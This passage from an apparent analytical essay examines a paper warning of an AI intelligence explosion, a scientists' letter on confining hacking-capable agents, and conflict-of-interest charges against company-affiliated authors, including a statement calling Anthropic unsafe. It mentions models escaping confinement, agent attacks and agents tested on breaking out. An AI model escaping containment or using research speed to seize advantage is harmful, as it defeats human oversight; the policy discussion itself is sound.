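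The quarrel has little bearing on the paper, which gives no probability of extinction and doesn't depend on Hinton's past forecasts. Huang doesn't seem to doubt that AI is powerful. Axios names him among those who had openly invoked the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and he said in the interview with Klein that AI labs should not ship products they can't control. That position is compatible with the paper, but a rule about shipping wouldn't cover a model that speeds up research or escapes while it is still inside the company.

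### The containment letter

Hinton and Bengio were among about 400 scientists who signed an open letter on containment the day Hinton's interview appeared. They call for a new international organisation that would decide how securely developers must confine models with hacking skills, and keep a record of the cases in which confinement fails.

The letter's proposal is narrower than the paper's and probably easier to agree on, because people can want hacking agents kept off the internet without believing in an intelligence explosion. 董静 reported that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, blamed the summer's attacks on weak security around the agents, not on any inherent drive towards autonomy. His explanation conflicts with more alarming interpretations of the attacks, but it is a good argument for the letter. Inspectors could also test a containment standard today by having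 agents try to break out.

Better containment would do little to reduce the other dangers the paper describes. An agent that never leaves its network can still speed up AI research and give its owner a decisive lead over everyone else.

### The authors who work for AI companies

The paper lists four of its 22 authors (Pachocki, Clark, Horvitz and Korinek) under companies that develop AI. It lists Song only under a university, but Song also works for Meta, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. An obvious objection is that people who fear an intelligence explosion shouldn't be helping to bring one about.

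On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety organised the bluntest statement of this charge, directed at Anthropic as a company rather than at the paper. The statement calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. By 24 November, the Center had more than 1,000 signatures. People with such different views can't all have signed for the same reason, so the number is better evidence of distrust in Anthropic than of agreement about the danger.

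Much of the charge would apply equally to OpenAI, which is openly working towards the same goal. Clark and Pachocki can answer, as Favaro and Clark did in June, that if one company stopped alone, the main effect would be to change who was in front. That is a stronger reason to want rules for everyone than to go as fast as the competition in the meantime, and Anthropic's own delay suggests that a company can slow down a little without giving up.

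A more cynical suspicion is that the company authors gain from the warning, though the paper's proposals don't fit this motive well. Investors may like the idea of a product that is about to improve itself, and Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public four weeks after the paper came out. Large companies can also benefit from rules that smaller ones can't afford to follow, and Gomez has argued that the big companies pursuing artificial general intelligence shouldn't dominate AI rulemaking. But Chan and colleagues would apply the strictest reporting and auditing to the companies whose systems are best at AI research, and would show inspectors how those companies spend their money and what has gone wrong.

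The best argument for listening to insiders is that they see the evidence first. Bengio made this argument on 9 September, after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to 董静, he said scientists at AI companies often notice risks months before a model's release, and that society needs their views to stay informed. Insiders do see the evidence first on automation, because nobody outside Anthropic could have worked out that AI led a quarter of its research.

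But insiders' access helps others only if insiders share what they know. The paper's company figures had already appeared elsewhere, and Pachocki has not described the internal results behind his own expectations, so the company authors add more credibility than data. Less senior employees may also find it harder to speak openly. By late July, more than 1,100 people had signed a public statement by employees of frontier AI companies about pacing AI development. Pachocki and Clark signed under their own names, but nearly a quarter of the signatories stayed anonymous.

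METR's time horizons and the economists' estimates of *r* come from outside the companies, so a reader who distrusts the company authors and sets aside their companies' figures still has reason to think an explosion is possible, though uncertain. That reader has much less reason to believe that AI is already taking over the research, but more reason to support compulsory reporting, because outsiders would be even less able to rely on what the companies choose to publish.
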